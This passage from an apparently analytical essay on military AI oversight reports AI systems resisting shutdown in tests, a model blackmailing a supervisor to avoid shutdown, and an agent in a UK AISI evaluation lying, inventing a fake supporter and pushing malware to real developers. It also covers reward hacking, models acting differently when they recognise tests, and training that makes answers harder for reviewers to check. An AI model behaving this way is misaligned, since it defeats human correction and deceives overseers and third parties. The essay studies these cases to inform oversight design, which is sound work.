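| Deactivation | A design requirement | One example of a safeguard |
| Audits | Methods and data are auditable | A state's own defense personnel can audit them |
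| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |

Some reference to human judgment remains, since both versions call on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they can make "context-informed judgments". This wording may be more useful than the phrase the drafters removed, because it ties judgment to knowing what a system can and can't do. But the endorsing states no longer promise any particular level of human judgment, not even the undefined "appropriate" level in DoD Directive 3000.09.

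The changes probably made the Declaration easier to sign. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that no other country publicly signed the February version, while more than 50 signed the later one. According to Just Security, wording on nuclear weapons was the main reason China did not support the document from the next REAIM summit, in September 2024. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so China may have objected more to the forum or the exact wording than to the idea.

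Removing the clause did not lead China to endorse the Declaration. The South China Morning Post called it "notably absent" from the countries that had done so by November 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports 47 endorsing countries as of late that month. The most recent published count appears to be "almost 60", given by Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, in October 2024. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) lists Israel, Ukraine and New Zealand among the later additions.

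*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) emphasizes that the Declaration is not legally binding and adds nothing to what international law already requires. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranked its commitments "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in the UN talks. The stricter treaty proposals concern weapons, however, while the Declaration applies to all military AI, including payroll software, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems. This gives it one advantage for addressing loss of control, since it would cover an unarmed agent on a supply network.

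Diplomacy around the Declaration seems to have slowed. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met in the United States and planned three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the Declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done", and suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

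The United States has also done little to support those summits. Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, endorsed a new non-binding text. The United States and China both declined. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the 2023 Declaration, but a voluntary promise depends heavily on the continued interest of the government that proposed it.

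### What a promise to switch systems off assumes

Under the final text, states should have safeguards against failure, such as "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when those systems "demonstrate unintended behavior". The February version was firmer, calling on states to design and engineer their military AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave. This was close to the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, which also calls for the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system. On paper, the Pentagon therefore holds itself to a stricter standard than the one other countries have endorsed.

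There is a reasonable case for the looser wording. If an army's payroll software starts overpaying people, switching it off could leave everyone unpaid, so correcting the payments would be better. Steene and Jenks say that safeguards should be stricter when the possible consequences are more serious. One of their examples is software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if the flight goes wrong. Leaving humans out of this decision makes the rocket safer because a person would react too slowly. A state can therefore honour the deactivation commitment without having a person deactivate the system.

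When a person has to stop a system, the commitment rests on several assumptions. Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed boat to patrol a strait for three days. On the second night, the boat starts following fishing vessels because its software mistakes their radars for a warship's.

Before anyone can deactivate a system for behaving in unintended ways, someone has to notice the behavior. If the boat sends only its position and speed, each report may look normal. If nobody became suspicious for two hours, the boat would travel 40 nautical miles at 20 knots. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and saw nothing wrong with the system's classification. Detection can also come after the damage, as when OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the week before.

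The command to stop then has to reach the boat. An enemy may be jamming the radio, or the boat may be behind an island. Engineers can program it to stop whenever it loses contact, but then anyone with a jammer can stop it too. A navy that expects to fight near a competent enemy will be reluctant to accept that, because it wanted an autonomous boat that could keep operating without contact.

Stopping also has to be safe. A boat that cuts its engine in a shipping lane could cause a collision, and a drone that does so falls on whatever is below. When the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without permission in 2003, it protected friendly aircraft but left the defended areas exposed to missiles. For many systems, "deactivate" therefore has to mean switching to a safer behaviour, such as returning to port, which depends on software that may have failed.

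Finally, the system must not resist deactivation. Today's uncrewed boats easily meet this condition. A command receiver wired directly to the engine works whatever the navigation software is calculating. Better radios, sensors and fallback plans can help with the other assumptions, but would not help much against software that could work out what the receiver was for and change its settings.

### The shutdown problem

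The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable goal-directed system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Nate Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015 as part of a broader aim called corrigibility. In the summary by Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a corrigible agent would:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
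- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

An agent can resist deactivation even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead". If fetching the coffee is its only goal, the robot therefore has a reason to keep people away from its off switch.

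Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can give it a reason to interfere with the button. The agent does better by preventing shutdown if the reward is too small, and by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, if it is too large. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise work normally. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

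The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing. The agent can lower this to 0.1 by locking the door, or raise it to 0.9 by trying to press the button itself. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, doing nothing is worth 7 on average, locking the door 9.4 and trying to press the button 4.6, so the agent locks the door. If shutdown is worth 12 instead, doing nothing is worth 11, locking the door 10.2 and trying to press the button 11.8, so the agent tries to shut itself down. The agent has a reason to interfere unless the two outcomes are worth exactly the same to it.

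Thornley's theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet six conditions, whether or not it has values like these. Most of the conditions are familiar from decision theory, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The most contestable is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad objects that nobody in this setup has asked the agent to shut down. His dog drops things it would rather eat when he tells it to, and an agent that cares about what people want could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that something had gone wrong. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that an agent, like his dog, can be imperfectly obedient without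 being so indifferent to people that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves that advanced AI will be dangerous. It is less reassuring to a military buyer, who can't assume that training has given an agent the dog's respect for commands. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have argued that it might well not. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, then for each goal that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, they can construct another that doesn't, by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. Both goals fit the training equally well, and the chance that the agent favours shutdown approaches zero as the number of such states grows.

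The weak point is the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Thorstad observes that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training included none. Today's models do apply what they learn to new cases, but they sometimes apply the wrong lesson, as did the agent that learned to run to the coin's old position. Experiments must therefore determine how reliably a model obeys a shutdown request.

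Thornley has also worked on a remedy: building agents that have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one, and so have no reason to resist shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in a grid where they collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose between game lengths almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

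Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent prolongs the game and takes the 100, while an agent that picks the length at random averages about 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A commander is unlikely to want a reconnaissance drone that decides at random whether to refuel, but the loss of usefulness might be acceptable in a system that could do enormous harm if it resisted shutdown.

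### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest making the agent uncertain about what people want. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly how good its planned action would be. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

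Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average values of its choices, if the human always decides correctly, are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows a good action and blocks a bad one. The robot has no incentive to disable its off switch, since the human will use it only when that serves the robot's own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any robot that is uncertain whether its action is good or bad, as long as the human is perfectly rational.

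Real overseers make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

If the human errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40 percent the robot does better by ignoring the human. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to a human who errs less often than it does.

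Both of the invented reviewers from the discussion of automation bias would pass. Waiting is worth about 3.5 with the trusting reviewer, who approves 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 2 percent of correct ones. It is worth 4.4 with the suspicious reviewer, who approves 10 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 20 percent of correct ones.

A more confident robot would bypass the suspicious reviewer. If it thinks its action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 9, while waiting for that reviewer is worth 7.55, because the reviewer blocks so many good actions. Waiting for the trusting reviewer is worth 9.01, barely more than acting. If a human is equally likely to err on good and bad actions, waiting is better only if they err less than 5 percent of the time. Bypassing the human may be the right choice when the robot really is that reliable. Hadfield-Menell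 and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot relies on its own estimate, which could be wrong. If the true probability is still 0.6, a robot that believes it is 0.95 will bypass a reviewer who errs 10 percent of the time, even though waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that more uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty makes a robot too inefficient to be useful. An agent that asked about each of 4,000 daily commands would be very deferential, but its overseer would soon be approving them without reading them.

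The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. A robot that wanted only to maximize the number of targets it strikes would disable the switch however wise the human was, because a veto would tell it nothing relevant to that goal and waiting could only reduce the number it hits. The game is therefore a proposal for how to design an agent, and a developer still has to find a way to make the agent want what is good for the human. A language model acquires its behaviour through training, so its developers can't simply insert the robot's uncertainty and good intentions.

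### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI-safety organization, ran the most comprehensive test so far of whether language models let people shut them down. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the models ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

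The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

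The high initial rates are less alarming than they look, because the models had a task to finish and no indication that anyone wanted the shutdown for a good reason. They may have treated the script as an obstacle to the task, as a person might dismiss a pop-up warning that the computer is about to restart.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found further support for this explanation in 2025. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to run the command for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so confusion seems to explain most of the results better than a drive to survive.

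Unclear instructions less easily explain the result of an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025. Its model Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This scenario was also invented, so it doesn't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

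Thorstad concludes that such tests are far from showing that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. None of the models in the Palisade test could have caused serious harm by carrying on, the test was a single study of one task, and under the simplest instruction, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These points fairly limit what the test shows about human extinction.

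An officer who has ordered an agent to stop is concerned first with whether it stops. If it carries on because it misread the order, the order has still failed. The reason matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since a clearer order will help with a confused agent but not with one that understands the order and works around it. Even a low failure rate could matter. If an officer ordered 500 agents to stop at once and each had a 2 percent chance of carrying on, about ten would still be running.

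No published repeat of the Palisade test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The successors to o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 may resist shutdown more or less often than those models did. Developers could have trained newer models to respect shutdown requests, but newer models are also better at getting around obstacles.

### Which military systems could resist shutdown

Thornley's setup suggests a way to sort military systems. The shutdown problem arises only if a system pursues a goal over time and can act to change its chance of being switched off. Most military AI doesn't meet both conditions.

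| System | Can it affect its own shutdown? | More likely reason a stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | No | The crew has seconds to notice a mistake |
| Loitering munition | No | An enemy jams the radio link |
| Image classifier in Maven | No | Nobody notices that it has become less accurate |
| Language model that only answers questions | Only through what it tells people | Officers have come to depend on it |
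| AI agent with access to a military network | Possibly | It can change the software that is supposed to stop it |

An AI fighter pilot is a borderline case. In December 2022, AI agents flew an American X-62A test jet through advanced fighter manoeuvres over California. Such an agent pursues a goal, but if it can only move the aircraft's controls, and a separate circuit lets a person take over, none of its actions affects that circuit. That could change if engineers later gave the agent control of the aircraft's communications.

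The software agent is different because its work may require access to the things that could stop it. An agent that maintains a supply network might have permission to restart servers, edit scheduled tasks and change other programs' passwords. If its off switch is a script on one of those servers, the agent is in much the same position as the models in the Palisade test. Even if it isn't hostile, an agent ordered to keep the network running might delete an unfamiliar script that kept shutting down one of the programs, without recognizing that the program was itself.

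The best precaution is to put the off switch where the agent can't reach it. A separate team could hold the power to cut off the agent's computers or revoke its credentials, using equipment that the agent doesn't maintain. This is much easier than solving the shutdown problem, and it works on a confused agent as well as a misaligned one. It fails if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, and it is hard to use if the supply network can't run without the agent. Stopping the agent could then leave units without fuel or ammunition, which is a larger version of the navy's problem with the drifting boat.

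Armed forces could also test whether their agents stop when ordered to. They would have to give the order without warning during real tasks, including tasks the agent would fail by stopping, and repeat the test each time the model was replaced. The Declaration already calls on states to test the safety of military AI throughout its life, so the endorsing countries could add shutdown drills without negotiating a new text.

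## Overseers who can be persuaded or deceived

An off switch that an agent can't reach still works only if somebody decides to use it. If the agent on the supply network can convince the officer in charge that an odd file transfer is a routine backup, it can avoid being shut down without access to the switch. Many human checks have this weakness, because the overseer knows the system's behaviour mainly from what the system displays or writes.

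### When errors depend on the person checking

Automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, and the machine does nothing to exploit it. Patriot's operators were bad at recognizing a false track, but that was not why the radar produced one. If the Army had measured how often crews caught such errors, it could have expected a similar rate the following month. A measured rate is no longer a reliable guide when a system's errors depend on what its reviewer is likely to miss.

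In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 wrong recommendations. Fifty of the errors are easy to spot, such as coordinates that put a tank in the sea, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of them. The other fifty are hard, such as an outdated report of who lives in a house, and the reviewer catches 20 percent. Five easy errors and 40 hard ones get through, 45 in all. If the system instead produced 100 hard errors, 80 would get through even though the reviewer was just as careful, and an official who had tested the reviewer on the mixed set would still expect 45.

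Training can produce a model that misleads its reviewers without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model whenever a reviewer approves its answer, training will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard, and reviewers miss 5 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. If training removes 40 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, the total falls from 100 to 60, which looks like a large improvement, but the number that reviewers miss falls only from 45 to about 41.

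A system can also make an easily caught error hard to catch by giving the reviewer a convincing reason to accept it. How well this works depends partly on how persuasive the system is.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

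| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

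Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the debaters. The limits also cut the systems' factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

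Across the experiments, partners who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made many false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up. This suggests that an overseer may not notice false statements in a long, fluent report.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

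When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign, but it would not help an officer who approves a strike ten minutes after reading the argument for it.

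These participants were giving opinions on policy, where there is often no right answer, or giving away at most a pound. An officer reviewing a target has professional training, other evidence to consult and a much stronger reason to be careful. Knowledge helped a little, since the AI systems' lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. But the participants had no history with the system, whereas an officer might work with the same one for months. Researchers disagree on whether that would make it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalization had only small effects.

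### Training a model to win approval

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. Two years earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model could become misleading without such an instruction. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards answers people rate highly.

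The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

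After RLHF, people approved the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65 percent after. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 percent. The evaluators were trying as hard as before, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. In the reading task, evaluators' judgments after RLHF were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

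The setup behind this result, which looked like a direct demonstration of the 100-error example, had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that scored the answers during training was not given the passages. The model therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the judge could reward answers only for sounding plausible.

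Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the reading task with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer became less accurate as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

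The 2024 experiment is thus poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. It is stronger evidence about the human evaluators, who did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers. This suggests that a model rewarded for sounding right, without the means to be right, can become much harder to check. A military contractor could recreate those conditions by accident, for example by rewarding a planning model when officers accept its recommendations while withholding the intelligence it needs to make good ones.

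### Deception and the recognition of tests

A model can give a misleading answer simply out of a habit that training has rewarded. Researchers call it strategic deception when a model conveys something false, or hides something true, to achieve a goal. Anthropic's blackmail test and the sabotage tests on GPT-6 Astra showed that models can act against the people supervising them when the situation or the instructions push them to.

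Testing for such behaviour is difficult because a model may recognize the test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether extra training could stop OpenAI's models from acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing the tests, and an official who saw only the improved scores might overestimate how well the models would behave in real use.

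Short tests can also miss problems simply because they allow too little time. Before allowing wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in the spring of 2026, Anthropic added a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks across several connected systems were hard to reproduce in a day. The Institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to keep using a model.

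A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude acted on the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it. A model that thinks it is being tested may be more cautious if it thinks people are checking its conduct, and less cautious if it thinks the targets are imaginary.

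### The refusal on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar experience in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action aimed at real people or organizations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

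The most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). A Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose such a change, but it takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was a "human in the loop", to use the term applied to weapons.

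The first person known to have objected was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. He posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The agent denied this and wrote "I don't think your warning is fair", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. It also invented an engineer in Germany who agreed that the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept the change.

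Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in his own isolated environment and had Anthropic's Claude chatbot help him evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The code was malicious. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

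Human review worked here even though the agent researched its reviewers, lied to them and invented support for its change. Demir and the maintainer had some advantages that many military reviewers lack. They could examine the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and they had no deadline. Refusing also carried almost no risk, because the program would go on working without the change, whereas a missile crew that dismisses a genuine warning may be killed.

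Catching the problem also took some luck. Demir had time to look at strangers' code because more than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships. The maintainer might have caught the problem without him, but nobody had assigned Demir to check anything. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

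AISI's own supervision worked less well. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, but general security monitoring didn't detect it until July 28 because nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute now plans to add live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions and to tighten limits on internet access.

### Is the evidence too artificial?

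Much of this evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to produce trouble. Hackenburg's team told its models to persuade, and faulty software gave the models in the 2024 experiment little chance to be truthful. AISI removed safeguards that the public versions have, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task.

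The AISI agent may not have understood that it was dealing with real people either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in reasoning AISI published, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the picture mixed. If the agent did think the developers were part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do to people it knew to be real.

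These are good reasons not to treat any of the results as a forecast of how often deployed systems will deceive their overseers. But nobody told the AISI agent to deceive anyone, and it sometimes took unauthorized actions even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic called the agent's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

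Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library and, after a maintainer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

The objection that somebody prompted the deception also matters less for an army than for most users, because an enemy who gains access to a military system, or a disloyal insider, could instruct it to mislead its reviewers. Armed forces already plan for forged messages and double agents without first asking how often these occur naturally. They have the same reason to find out how well their reviewers cope with a system that tries to persuade them.

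### Helping overseers catch hard errors

The usual proposals are to add reviewers, give them independent information, or have other AI systems help them. The value of these measures depends on whether they catch the errors that a single reviewer misses. The table again uses the invented system that makes only hard errors, and assumes that any one reviewer can block a recommendation.

| Invented arrangement | Hard errors that pass, out of 100 |
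|---|---:|
| One reviewer who catches 20 percent | 80 |
| A second reviewer who misses exactly the same errors | 80 |
| A second reviewer who catches 20 percent of what the first one misses | 64 |
| One reviewer with an AI critic that raises the catch rate to 60 percent | 40 |
| A second reviewer with a separate source who catches 90 percent of what the first one misses | 8 |

The second row is closest to the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, in which crews of two missed as many events as people working alone. Apparent agreement among reviewers can also be part of a deception, as with the engineer invented by the GitHub agent. A maintainer on a public website may not know who is behind an account, but a ministry can at least make sure that its second reviewer is a real person whom the system cannot contact.

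The case for independent information is the strongest, though it rests on an anecdote and some arithmetic rather than a controlled trial. Demir began to doubt himself while reading the agent's arguments and stopped doubting after he ran the code. Military reviewers can sometimes make a similar check by sending a drone to look at a building. They have no such test for other questions, such as whether destroying a bridge would widen a war.

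Limiting how much a system may write is easier. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, restricting AI systems to about 50 words per message and a human pace removed their advantage over coached debaters. A ministry could require each recommendation to fit on half a page and rest on a few claims that the reviewer can check. However, the restricted systems were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a strict limit might cut out a fact that the reviewer needed.

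The most ambitious proposal is to have AI systems help the human overseer. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If one claims that a bridge carries no civilian traffic, the other has an incentive to point to a timetable showing that buses cross it. The judge only has to recognize the flaw when the opposing system presents it, not find it unaided. In a simpler version, one AI system looks for mistakes in another's work.

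Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers, which suggests that persuasiveness can help an overseer when both sides have it. According to Chandna and colleagues, however, the judges in that work had several sources of information besides the argument. Debate may help much less when the judge can't check either side's claims. Both systems may also miss the same flaw, especially if they are copies of one model, and then neither will point it out to the judge.

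Wen and colleagues complained that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. This gap is serious because an assistant that raised the reviewer's catch rate for easy errors from 90 to 95 percent and did nothing for hard ones would stop only two or three more of the 100 errors in the original mixed example. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but little better than guessing on the team's own models. Those models came from the flawed training setup, so the result may not hold for others, but it is a reason to doubt a detector that has passed only one kind of test.

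Demir's use of Claude shows both the benefit and the risk of AI help. Claude probably made him more confident in a correct judgment, but it came from the same company as the model behind the attack. If the chatbot had shared whatever tendency led the agent to call the code harmless, he might have withdrawn his warning. Overseers who rely on an AI assistant can also develop automation bias towards it.

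Testing reviewers on cases with known answers could measure how well all of these aids work, provided the cases include errors that are hard to catch, such as mistakes that earlier reviewers approved.

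## Misalignment that arises in training and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A reviewer can reject a model's bad recommendation but can't undo the training that produced it. Before the reviewer approves anything, automatic graders at an AI company may have scored millions of the model's attempts, most of which no person read. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behavior to habits its models picked up in training.

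### How training rewards the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, however the model got the score. In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, and a checking program awards one point for each correct result. Unknown to the developer, 200 of the tasks are missing files, so a model can earn points on them only by cheating. A model that works honestly solves 60 percent of the other 800 and earns 480 points. Another model works honestly until it gets stuck, then searches the computer for the answer and finds it half the time. It gains another 260 points from the 520 tasks it would have failed, for a total of 740, so training pushes the model towards searching.

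AI researchers call this reward hacking, and catching most of the cheats may not stop it. If a monitor detects 80 percent of them and cancels their points, the cheating model still scores 532 and beats the honest one. The developer would have to deduct more than a quarter of a point for each detected cheat for the honest model to score higher. Even then, undetected cheats would still earn points, so training may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

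OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion gives examples from the company's training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the time and also earned the reward. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to punish.

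A model can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward it received was correct. Suppose engineers train an agent to keep a base's fuel tanks at least half full and score it by the gauge readings. The gauges work in all 10,000 training runs, so an agent that tries to keep the tanks full behaves identically to one that tries to keep the readings high, and nothing in the training data favours the right goal. After the agent enters service, a gauge sticks at 90 percent. An agent trying to keep the tanks full might notice that trucks have been filling up for days and order more fuel, but one trying to keep the readings high has no reason to, just as the coin-collecting agent had no reason to look for a coin that had moved.

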